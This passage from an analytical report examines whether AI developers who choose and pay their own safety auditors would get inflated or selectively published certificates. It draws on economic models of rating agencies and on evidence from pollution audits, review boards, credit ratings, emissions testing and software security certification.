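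### When a fee outweighs a reputation

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, allow the auditor to lie. It sets a fee, runs its test and proposes a verdict, and the developer pays only if it decides to publish. No developer pays to publish a refusal, so an auditor that honestly reports a bad result earns nothing. If it approves the system anyway, it collects the fee but may lose its reputation. It lies when

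f > e × p × R.

Here f is the fee, e is the probability that the bad test result is correct, and p is the probability that an unsafe system visibly fails. R is the future profit the auditor would lose if readers stopped believing it. The right-hand side is therefore the average cost to the auditor of a false certificate.

Suppose that a bad result is correct 80 per cent of the time, that one unsafe system in ten has a visible accident, and that the auditor's reputation is worth $20 million. Certifying a system that failed then costs the auditor $1.6 million on average, so the auditor would do it for a fee of $2 million but not for $1 million.

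The fee an auditor can charge depends on who reads its certificates. Bolton and colleagues divide readers into sophisticated ones, who understand the auditor's incentives, and trusting ones, who believe every certificate. If the auditor approves everything, sophisticated readers ignore its certificates, so the developer pays only for the effect on trusting readers. Suppose a certificate would bring in an extra $4 million if all customers were trusting. An auditor without competitors could then charge $2 million if half of them were trusting, and it would profit from lying once more than 40 per cent were.

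Below that share, the auditor in this model does better by being honest, but it must also keep its fee under $1.6 million. Sophisticated readers know that a higher fee would tempt it to lie, so they would stop believing its certificates.

The condition also explains why Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer bad investments fail. They expect the same when a client brings repeat business or large deals, and Hirth (2017) describes the temptation to inflate ratings as strongest with issuers that can offer a lot of future business. A few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so an auditor that offends one of them could lose a large share of its market.

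Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can always tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. They call this assumption "somewhat extreme", and it seems even less likely to hold for AI. An accident doesn't show what the auditor's tests found, so the auditor can plausibly claim that the tests missed the fault. If only half of visible accidents exposed a false certificate, the average cost of one to the auditor in the example would fall to $800,000, and the auditor would now accept the $1 million fee.

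Elamin, in *Believe Only What You See*, is more hopeful. In his repeated model, an agency whose ratings nobody can ever verify has no reason to reveal what it knows. If there is any chance of verification, however small, a patient enough agency will tell the truth. But the smaller that chance, the more patient the agency must be, so a young auditing firm that needs next month's fees may not be patient enough.

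### Does competition restrain auditors?

A second auditor both weakens and strengthens the temptation to lie. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the developer may buy both certificates, and each auditor can charge only for what its own certificate adds. If half of the readers are trusting and a second certificate adds a quarter as much as the first, each auditor can charge $500,000 for a false certificate, compared with $2 million for a sole auditor.

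However, competition also reduces the future profits an auditor risks by lying. If each auditor's reputation is worth $10 million, a false certificate costs the auditor $800,000 on average, and both auditors stay honest. At $5 million, the average cost falls to $400,000 and both lie.

Competition can reduce catering or increase it, but it always makes shopping easier. If a developer passes one honest auditor's test and fails another's, it publishes only the pass. Sophisticated readers notice that the second certificate is missing, while trusting readers treat the first as all the evidence. Bolton and colleagues find that under a broad range of conditions, two agencies produce a smaller total benefit than one, even though two ratings could contain more information. In a two-period version of their model, where an agency's reputation is worth the business it can expect later, one agency always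 produces the larger total. These totals include only issuers, agencies and investors, so they would leave out any harm from AI to people outside the market.

Other models give different results on catering. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also weigh fees against reputation and find that competing agencies are more prone to inflate ratings than a monopolist. Bizzotto, however, finds that when agencies care little about their reputation, competition can lead issuers to put more effort into the quality of what they sell. In his model, issuers hire every available agency, so competition gives investors more ratings to compare. This assumption excludes the selective publication that causes the harm in Bolton and colleagues' model.

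A better auditor may not drive out a worse one, even when new auditors can enter the market freely. Jeon and Lovo show that a rather incompetent established rating agency can dominate such a market, with no threat from newcomers, if investors and issuers trust it to be sincere and no agency can charge more for a low rating than for a high one.

*Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2013) models competition between an accurate, expensive auditor and a cheaper, less accurate one. All investors in the model are sophisticated, and a company can't go to a second auditor, so any damage must come from auditors catering to companies. When auditors can choose what to report, competition pushes the better one to behave more like the weaker one. Making auditors liable for mistakes doesn't improve accuracy, because companies that must have an audit pay higher fees to cover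 the cost. Penalizing company managers for false statements works much better.

The two models also lead to different advice about fees. In Bolton and colleagues' model, making the client pay regardless of the verdict removes the agency's reason to cater to the client, though the client can still shop. Xu and colleagues find that when auditors face liability or care about their reputation, good reports require a fee that depends on the verdict. A liable auditor takes a risk only when it approves, so without a premium for that risk it might refuse systems that deserve to pass. An upfront fee may therefore work badly with strict liability.

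### What can readers infer from silence?

A trusting reader infers nothing from a missing certificate, while a more suspicious one asks why the developer has none. Suppose everyone knows that a developer holds a safety grade from 1 to 5, with all grades equally likely, and that it could publish the grade for free. If readers treated silence as an average grade of 3, developers with a 4 or 5 would publish. The developers still silent would then average 2, so those with a 3 would publish as well, and then those with a 2. Economists call this *unravelling*. Only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish, so hidden refusals do no harm here, because readers correctly infer that a silent developer has the worst grade.

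The argument fails if readers don't know whether there is anything to hide. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) mentions work by Sangiorgi, Spatt and co-authors on the resulting *winner's curse*. Readers see only the ratings that issuers chose to publish, so these tend to be too favourable, and even sophisticated readers must discount them.

The fallible auditors from earlier can illustrate how well a discount works. Their tests pass 90 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and 80 per cent of all systems are safe. Half of the developers ask one auditor and half ask two, and they publish whatever certificates they get. Out of 1,000 systems, 484 have exactly one certificate.

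| Systems with one certificate | Safe | Unsafe | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer asked one auditor | 360 | 20 | 94.7% |
| Developer asked two and hid a refusal | 72 | 32 | 69.2% |
| All | 432 | 52 | 89.3% |

A careful reader who can't tell the two groups apart should treat every single certificate as 89.3 per cent reliable. This figure is right on average, so the reader isn't misled, but the certificate is less useful. A reader who requires 75 per cent reliability will accept all these systems, including those with a hidden refusal, while one who requires 90 per cent will reject them all, including 380 that no auditor refused. Developers that asked only one auditor lose out because others hide their refusals, and they would gain if they could prove that no auditor had refused them.

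Even a rule that every verdict must be public would not end shopping altogether. Bolton and colleagues point out that it stops only explicit shopping, in which an issuer asks for a rating and then suppresses it. An issuer that can predict the verdict doesn't need to ask. Farhi and colleagues quote the legal scholar John Coffee, who describes rating agencies charging one fee to advise a client on the likely rating and a second to deliver it. A client that disliked the prediction never applied, so there was no refusal that could be published.

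Costs and noise complicate the inference further. In the standard theory, if publishing costs money, some developers with mediocre results stay silent because the benefit doesn't cover the cost. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) also assumes that readers see the published information only imprecisely. Readers then can't fully distinguish a weak company that publishes from slightly better ones, but they would place it among the very worst if it stayed silent. If the cost is small enough, every company publishes.

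At higher costs there are two equilibria. In one, few companies publish, and raising the cost further reduces their number. In the other, many companies publish, and raising the cost leads even more to do so. A company in this second equilibrium will pay the higher cost only if silence looks bad enough, which requires that only companies with very bad news stay silent.

Bertomeu and colleagues use this to explain why many large firms buy environmental and social ratings that critics consider expensive and unreliable. Not having a rating sends a bad signal. Controls on rating quality could reduce the number of firms that buy one. Even if almost every AI developer held a certificate, the certificates might not be informative, since developers might hold them only to avoid suspicion.

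### From the strict auditor to the lenient one

Farhi and colleagues study applicants who try a demanding certifier first and move down if it refuses. Their main example is an author who submits a paper to a top journal, is rejected in secret, and then tries a lesser journal. In their model, the strict certifier approves only high-quality products, the lenient one approves anything acceptable, and neither makes mistakes. Applicants don't know the quality of their own products. Certifiers follow the disclosure policy they announce, so they never sell a false verdict.

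Suppose half of all acceptable AI systems have a wide safety margin and half have a narrow one. A certificate earns its developer 10 points if readers are sure the margin is wide, 4 if they are sure it is narrow, and 7 if they think both are equally likely. A second application causes a delay that reduces the payoff by 10 per cent.

If all developers go straight to the lenient auditor, its certificate is worth 7 points. But a developer can do better by secretly trying the strict auditor first. Half the time it passes and earns 10 points, and otherwise it gets the lenient certificate after a delay and earns 6.3, for an average of 8.15. Other developers reason the same way, so the lenient auditor ends up certifying only systems that the strict one has refused. Readers realise this, and the value of the lenient certificate drops to 4 points, or 3.6 after the delay.

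Developers now earn 6.8 points on average, less than the 7 they earned when nobody tried the strict auditor. No developer can do better by skipping the strict auditor on its own, because a lenient certificate earns only 4 points, even for a developer that has never been refused. As more developers try the strict auditor, a lenient certificate looks worse, which gives the others more reason to try the strict auditor too.

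If refusals are public, readers can see which developers went straight to the lenient auditor, and they give those developers the full 7 points. That is better than the 6.8 a developer can expect from trying the strict auditor first, so all developers now start with the lenient one. Developers gain from this, but readers no longer learn which systems have a wide margin. Farhi and colleagues find more generally that mandatory transparency benefits sellers and leaves buyers less informed about quality, though not necessarily worse off.

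Farhi and colleagues' result is not a good argument against publishing refusals of AI systems on safety grounds, because it assumes that auditors never approve a dangerous product. When auditors can make mistakes and answer only for their own certificates, hidden refusals make false passes much more likely, as in the earlier example with five auditors. The result applies better to a mark of distinction awarded above a minimum standard that every auditor enforces reliably.

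Certifiers have their own reasons to keep refusals secret. Applicants may prefer a certifier that spares them the stigma of a public refusal. A strict certifier also gains market power, because secrecy makes every lenient certificate suspect. And publishing refusals wouldn't help a certifier sort its applicants by quality. An auditor can therefore cater to developers by keeping refusals secret, even if all its verdicts are honest.

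Farhi and colleagues mention that in 2009 the College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university entrance test, began to let students choose which of their scores universities would see. The competing ACT had long allowed this. Stanford's head of admissions publicly asked whether the change was meant to benefit students or was a response to losing market share.

### A laboratory market with unreliable certificates

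In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) tested how certificates affect a market with two competing sellers. Each seller knew the quality of its own product, but the buyers and the other seller did not. A seller could pay for a certificate, look at the result and decide whether to publish it. Sellers that published nothing could still make claims about quality, including false ones.

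Shapiro and Vu compared markets with no certification, accurate certification and noisy certification. A noisy certificate gave the true quality with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value from the possible range. They ran each type of market with qualities spread evenly from 50 to 100 (average 75) and again from 80 to 100 (average 90). They also varied the fee and the accuracy of the noisy certificates.

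Sellers bought certificates more often when these were accurate than when they were noisy, so often that Shapiro and Vu call it over-certification. We would expect this if sellers feared that buyers would read silence as bad news, since an accurate certificate is a good seller's surest way to avoid suspicion. It also fits the equilibrium in Bertomeu and colleagues' model in which many companies publish and greater accuracy leads to more disclosure. Where few companies publish, greater accuracy should reduce disclosure. But this evidence is indirect, because sellers may simply have put more value on a certificate they could rely on, and their purchases don't show how buyers interpreted silence.

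The main finding is that sellers earned more with noisy certificates than with accurate ones, for most fees and levels of accuracy. The difference was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged from 80 to 100. Accurate certification was less profitable even before fees, so extra spending on certificates doesn't fully explain the difference. Sellers with noisy certificates charged the highest prices and kept the largest share of the total gain from trade.

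Noisy certificates can help sellers by making similar products look different. If both products have a quality of 90 and accurate certificates show this, buyers choose the cheaper one and competition drives the price down. Suppose instead that the certificates are 80 per cent accurate, qualities range from 80 to 100, and the results are 95 and 85. If every seller certifies and publishes, buyers should expect qualities of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 = 94 and 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 90 = 86. The seller with the higher result can then charge 8 more than its rival, although the products are equally good.

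Noise also makes real differences in quality harder to see, which hurts sellers of better products. In Shapiro and Vu's theory, this second effect is the larger one if buyers care only about average quality, but it can be the smaller one if buyers particularly dislike disappointment. Shapiro and Vu suspect that buyers in the experiment also disagreed about what the certificates meant, which would weaken competition further.

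The experiment suggests that competing developers could prefer an unreliable auditing industry even if no developer hid a refusal and no auditor lied. However, it studied consumer goods in a laboratory, a setting very different from AI safety.

### Paying auditors to be vigilant

If developers' money tempts auditors to be lenient, a government could add payments of its own. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask what the government should pay for when it can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Auditors in their model first decide whether to invest in expensive testing, which detects some unsafe companies. Auditors that don't invest detect none. An AI company sees whether its auditor has invested, then decides whether to develop its system safely.

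Bova and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating everything in advance. Their simulated market has 50 auditors and 50 companies. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when their auditor is thorough.

Whether a payment works depends on this last group. Suppose an auditor earns 1 point less by being thorough, and the government offers 2 points per company. The table shows the auditor's total when the company is safe only under a thorough auditor.

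| The government pays | Thorough auditor | Cheap auditor |
|---|---|---|
| every auditor | 1 | 2 |
| only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| every auditor except one that missed an unsafe company | 1 | 0 |

Paying every auditor leaves the cheap one better off than the thorough one. If auditors instead earn a bounty for each catch, the thorough auditor goes unpaid, because its presence deters the company from taking risks and leaves nothing to catch. The third scheme, which Bova and colleagues call *vigilant incentives*, pays the thorough auditor for deterrence and withholds payment from the cheap one because the company takes risks which that auditor misses.

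The scheme works only if the government can discover what auditors miss. If it does so with probability q, a cheap auditor in the example earns 2 × (1 − q) points on average, so thoroughness earns more only if q is above one half. A government that discovers misses that often must already be monitoring AI companies closely, and Bova and colleagues accept this as a requirement. The scheme also doesn't reward thoroughness when companies are safe whatever the auditor does. A cheap auditor then earns 2 points and a thorough one 1, so auditors could lose their skills during such a period.

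Generous payments can also lead to what Bova and colleagues call overregulation, in which auditors slow companies down although the risk is low. Their measure of what is good for society should be read with care, because in the basic model it is the sum of the companies' own payoffs. By that measure, if skipping safety work makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, two reckless companies do better than two careful ones as long as the risk of disaster is below one in three, a level most members of the public would not consider low.

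The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), reports that reducing the number of auditors to about ten makes no difference, but reducing the number of AI companies to about ten weakens the benefit of the incentives. The second result matters for frontier AI, which has few companies. The model also matches each company with an auditor instead of letting the company choose. If companies could choose, those that wanted to cut corners would look for a cheap auditor, so the results don't show that vigilant incentives would still work under certification shopping.

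### Should developers pay competing private verifiers?

Several American proposals would create the kind of market these models describe. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea of *regulatory markets*, in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators that a government licenses and holds to safety targets. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues for a version he calls *private governance* and compares it to the supervision of banks. The non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's idea into model legislation and backed a California bill, SB 813. According to AI Frontiers, the bill's drafters wanted to protect developers from some lawsuits if the developers met the standards of an accredited private body.

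Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers work closer to the technology and that competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. Bova and colleagues' simulations offer some support. When the size of the risk was uncertain, private regulators balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government control did. But the government in the simulations paid those regulators extra for vigilance and matched them with companies, so the results are weak evidence about verifiers that developers choose and pay themselves.

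The AI Frontiers essay objects to letting clients choose and pay their verifiers, because a verifier's income may then conflict with high standards. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, which a later section covers with other remedies. The models above firmly support the objection, but they don't show that every paid verifier will cater to its clients. An honest auditor can survive on client fees if it would lose enough by issuing a false certificate.

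Under Hadfield's and Ball's proposals, a government could raise the cost of being caught by withdrawing a verifier's licence, which would wipe out its future profits (R in Bolton and colleagues' condition). If the fee is $2 million and the licence is worth $20 million, the threat deters a false certificate only if more than one in ten comes to light. Serious AI accidents may be too rare to expose that many, so the government would have to find most of them through its own checks. The proposals would therefore still need the technical expertise that their supporters say governments lack, though perhaps less than direct regulation would.

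Connecticut's pilot scheme allows at most five verifiers. Such a limit makes each licence more valuable and gives developers fewer places to shop, both of which favour honest certificates. It also protects an incompetent verifier from new rivals and weakens the competition that Hadfield and Ball rely on to keep standards up to date.

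## What has happened in other industries where applicants choose their certifier?

In several industries, applicants who choose their certifier have obtained better verdicts than they deserved. The best evidence is that certifiers cater to applicants, and it comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. There is less evidence that applicants search among certifiers with fixed standards, partly because a successful search leaves little record. None of the studies below compared consulting certifiers one at a time with consulting them all at once, so they can test the models' assumptions about auditors but not the models' predictions about order.

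| Industry | How applicants consult certifiers | What the evidence mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | one auditor a year, chosen in advance | catering |
| US medical ethics boards | any number of boards, which need not know of one another | an error that a shopper could exploit |
| Credit ratings | several agencies, often with a preliminary rating first | catering in complex products, shopping in corporate bonds |
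| British company audits | one after another, by changing auditor | shopping or catering, which are hard to separate here |
| Vehicle emissions tests in New York | one after another | catering |
| Software security laboratories | one laboratory, chosen in advance | uneven standards, with little direct evidence of shopping |

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each of the plants discussed here chooses and pays a certified private firm to do the audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The High Court created the scheme and included some safeguards. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for filing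 inaccurate reports.

Regulators, auditors and plants all still considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). At such prices, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

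Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to be audited by private firms. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things for two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
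- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

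The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these plants. The table shows approximate results from that time for eight air and water pollutants.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the backcheck | 56% | 62% |
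| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. These reports were not honest mistakes, because honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the limit. Under the old system, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Only 19 per cent of backcheck readings were in that range, and 59 per cent were over the limit.

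Plants running their filters only on the day of the audit probably weren't the main cause of the gap. Plants in both groups knew their audit dates in advance, and those with stricter auditors had more reason to clean up for the visit. If this had been the main cause, the gap should have been at least as large under the reformed system.

### The same auditors reported differently

These results could still reflect plants searching among auditors whose standards are fixed. If some auditors were always strict and others always lax, plants with a free choice would pick the lax ones. Random assignment would then improve the reports without changing any auditor's behaviour.

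The experiment can test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Without comparing each firm only with itself, the difference was 15 points. If plants had mainly been choosing among firms with fixed standards, comparing each firm only with itself should have made the difference much smaller.

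This is strong evidence of catering, but it doesn't exclude some search. The 18-point figure comes from the auditors' reports alone, and a firm's paying clients might have been cleaner than the plants assigned to it. When Duflo and colleagues subtracted the backcheck readings to allow for this, the estimated effect within firms was smaller than the overall effect, and too imprecise to rule out zero. They also never observed a plant looking for a lenient auditor, but infer shopping from the low prices and from how auditors in such a market benefit from a reputation for leniency.

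The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Reported pollution in that group jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay change had a separate effect. The higher fee alone probably did little. An honest audit cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so an auditor that nobody checked would have earned more by taking the higher fee and continuing the usual practice.

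Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without backchecks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, and even with backchecks, an auditor who wasn't randomly assigned would still gain clients by being known as lenient. This fits Bolton and colleagues' model, in which an auditor lies if the fee exceeds the expected loss from being caught. Under the old system, the plant controlled the fee and a lying auditor was unlikely to be caught, and the reform changed both.

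Duflo and colleagues report some evidence, from a companion study, that even in the old market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices. This premium was evidently too small to keep most reports honest.

### Did better audits reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

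The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and plants slightly above the limit did little. This matches the regulator's record of penalties. When inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. More accurate audits therefore changed plants' behaviour where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

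Under both systems, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between plants that did and didn't submit, and their findings on auditors' reports held up. But an applicant that expects an honest auditor to refuse it may prefer to go without a certificate, and the reform did little to prevent that. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but describe this estimate as far from definitive.

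The regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong. A two-year trial can't show whether the people in such a system stay honest over the long term. Duflo and colleagues suggest that backcheckers might eventually begin to collude with auditors.

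### An invented medical device

In the United States, research on human subjects often needs approval from an *institutional review board* (IRB), which judges whether the risks are reasonable and whether participants will be properly informed. Universities used to run most of these boards, but researchers can now also hire independent ones. In 2007, a congressional committee began investigating the boards, and it later asked Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to test them. Medical Device Daily reported that the committee's questions included whether researchers were "IRB shopping".

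*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators made up a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. They picked three independent review boards for their light initial paperwork and sent each the same proposal. Two boards objected. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal, which an employee of the board later called "awful". A member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, whose minutes describe the device as "probably very safe", asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the study by seven votes to none.

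The approving board had accepted a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale, and took it as proof that the board didn't need to assess the device's risk. The board didn't search the FDA's online database, which would have shown no such clearance. The FDA later found that the board had broken several rules, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

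This looks more like error than a deliberate favour, although the two are hard to tell apart. The board advertised the speed of its reviews, so it may have skipped checks to attract clients. A rule requiring all three approvals would have stopped the study, but not a fraudulent researcher with a less alarming device, because none of the three boards questioned the forged medical licence.

We can infer little from one approval out of three about how common such boards are, because the GAO chose only three and selected them for light paperwork. The approval also doesn't show that real researchers shop for boards. In another part of the investigation, the GAO set up a fake board and advertised "Fast Approval!". One real company sent it an application to review, and five others made enquiries. There was clearly some demand for a quick review, but the companies may not have wanted a lenient one.

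Each board decided without seeing the others' verdicts, so the consultation was simultaneous. When the GAO later contacted the board that had called the proposal awful, someone there asked whether another board had approved it.

In 2002, the FDA invited comments on a rule that would have required sponsors and researchers to tell a board about any previous board's review. It withdrew the proposal in 2006, after concluding from the comments that shopping either did not occur or was not a large enough problem to justify a rule. That conclusion is some evidence against widespread shopping, but not strong evidence, because people in the system have few ways to notice a refusal that nobody has to disclose. The GAO's test three years later showed that shopping could succeed, though it may still be rare. The rule would also have relied on applicants to tell the truth, and the GAO's invented company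 lied about FDA clearance.

### When clients and certifiers choose each other

Outside experiments, clients and certifiers are not matched at random. A strict auditor may attract well-run companies that want to demonstrate their quality, and may then approve more of its clients than a lenient auditor does. A company in trouble is more likely to change auditors and also more likely to deserve a bad report. Simple comparisons of approval rates can therefore hide shopping or suggest it where there is none.

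Earlier research on company audits ran into this problem. Companies that changed auditors didn't seem to get better opinions afterwards, which suggested that opinion shopping rarely worked. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, Lennox (2000) instead asked what opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors.

An invented example shows the difference between the two questions. Suppose 100 struggling companies change auditors, and the new auditors give 50 of them a bad report. If the old auditors would have given 60 of them a bad report, 10 companies gained from the change. But comparing them with companies that kept their auditors would make the change look useless or harmful, because those companies are mostly healthy and only 5 per cent of them get a bad report.

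Lennox estimated statistically what reports companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about changing auditors, and found that unfavourable reports would have been more common. Companies can therefore also shop by staying with an auditor that is more lenient than the likely replacement, which a count of auditor changes would miss.

The method's weakness is that nobody can observe the opinions auditors never gave. If managers know something about their company's health that the statistical model leaves out, good prospects may look like successful shopping in the estimates. The result also doesn't show whether companies found auditors with lower fixed standards or whether the threat of leaving made auditors more lenient. But it weakens the earlier case against shopping, because if a struggling company gets a bad report after changing auditors, that doesn't show the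 change failed.

Credit ratings offer a better way to deal with matching, because several agencies often rate the same borrower. Duflo and colleagues summarise a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. Differences between companies can't easily explain this, because the study compared two ratings of each company. The result suggests that the agency catered to borrowers, though agencies may just use different methods for large clients.

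The introduction used Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's work on the debt pools sold before the financial crisis to separate shopping from catering. They also found that an agency tended to adjust its rating upwards, beyond what its own model supported, when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. An agency with a fixed standard would have had no reason to do this. Duflo and colleagues mention a related study of a single agency by Griffin and Tang. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these products more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the size of the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, a lack of expertise in the agency as a whole can't explain the difference.

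There is also evidence of shopping in the narrower sense. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Better Credit Ratings?*, found that American companies were more likely to have a new bond rated by agencies that had rated their existing bonds relatively favourably. Companies could use past ratings to predict how each agency would rate the new bond, so a duty to publish refusals would not stop this kind of shopping. Kronlund also found that investors demanded higher yields on bonds whose ratings this shopping was more likely to have biased. At least some bond investors are therefore less trusting than the theoretical models assume.

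The largest body of data comes from vehicle emissions tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more local competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. This is consistent with catering. Customers consult facilities sequentially, since they can go elsewhere after a failure, but a facility that fears losing a customer may pass the vehicle the first time.

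Facilities in busy areas might test cleaner cars, so the study had to adjust for differences between vehicles, and such adjustments are never complete. However, those differences alone would not explain why competition makes a failed customer more likely to leave. Because New York also restricts what facilities may charge for a test, they can't compete by lowering prices and have more reason to compete by being lenient. Gujarat's reform also fixed the fee, but it assigned auditors at random, so they couldn't win more work by being lenient.

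### Software security laboratories

The closest technical parallel to AI auditing is *Common Criteria*, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, and some government buyers require them. The vendor chooses and pays a private laboratory to test its product. The vendor also writes a *Security Target*, a document that defines which parts of the product the laboratory will examine and what those parts are supposed to do. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work.

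Critics have long argued that vendors pick laboratories that are cheap, quick or easy to satisfy. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) repeated this criticism from earlier work in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, but didn't measure how often vendors do this. They interviewed 18 specialists, ten about Common Criteria and eight about DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. The interviews do support the claim that different evaluators reach different judgments, which is one condition for shopping.

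Some of the Common Criteria specialists said that practice differed between America and Europe, and that it varied especially widely for complex products. One who oversaw laboratories said that reviews by national bodies didn't solve the problem. If a vendor supplies an argument without the underlying design evidence, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the argument is good. A second check could then miss a false certificate, because the second checker relies on the first one's information.

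The aircraft specialists were more positive. One saw evaluators in different countries "as doing the same things", and others described yearly workshops, shared position papers and continuous training. Aircraft manufacturers also can't sell without certification, and they have to involve evaluators from the start of development. This is modest evidence, because there were only eight interviews on aircraft software and only one person said that evaluators in different countries do the same things. But it suggests that evaluators of complex software can agree well enough that an applicant gains little by choosing among them.

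Common Criteria officials have tried to improve consistency by prescribing exact tests for each type of product. An official told Ferreira and colleagues that they had decided against reviewing source code, partly because it was slow and expensive and partly because the results were inconsistent. Standard tests give a vendor less reason to look for a lenient laboratory. But evaluators may miss flaws they could have found by reading the code, so certificates can become more consistent without becoming more reliable.

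Researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels, and someone defeated a certified card-payment terminal by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to an internal line. But these failures don't prove that the vendors shopped for their certificates. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, gives a rival explanation, based on public records and his work as an evaluator at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

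Patel describes nine kinds of failure and traces seven mainly to decisions the product team controls. For example, a vendor may copy claims from an older product's documents or write installation instructions that don't lead to the tested configuration. If the vendor states that another system handles logins, the laboratory doesn't examine them. Even a strict and honest laboratory can then certify what the Security Target describes while the customer relies on something else.

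Choosing what to examine can therefore serve the same purpose as choosing who examines it. Patel mentions consultants who aim for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate. A vendor that succeeds in this does not need a lenient laboratory. It resembles the developer in the persuasion models, which designs the test, more than it resembles a shopper trying several auditors.

The laboratory's discretion matters most in the search for unknown weaknesses. The standard can require an evaluator to look for known flaws in public sources and to follow up on suspicions, but it can't prescribe how to find a flaw that nobody has thought of. How far the search goes depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel expects commercial pressure to affect this search, because the vendor chose the laboratory. The missed flaw in the payment terminal could be an example, but it could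 equally be plain error, since apparently nobody had thought of such a cheap attack. Another flaw, called ROCA, was found in highly certified chips through sophisticated new cryptanalysis, which even a very diligent laboratory might not have anticipated.

Patel's account doesn't establish how common certification shopping is. It draws on one evaluator's experience at one laboratory. He doesn't say how often each failure occurs, so seven of the nine kinds could account for most bad certificates or only a few. An evaluator is also unlikely to know why a vendor picked the laboratory or which others it considered.

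Vendors probably rarely try one laboratory after another. An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a vendor that wants a lenient laboratory has good reason to find one before signing a contract. Outright refusals may also be uncommon. Patel describes laboratories that return documents until they meet the standard, and vendors that change the product or narrow their claims when a test fails. A public list of refusals would miss most of these revisions. To judge the certificate, a reader would need to know what the vendor removed from the Security Target during the evaluation.

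## How well do the models fit real AI evaluators?

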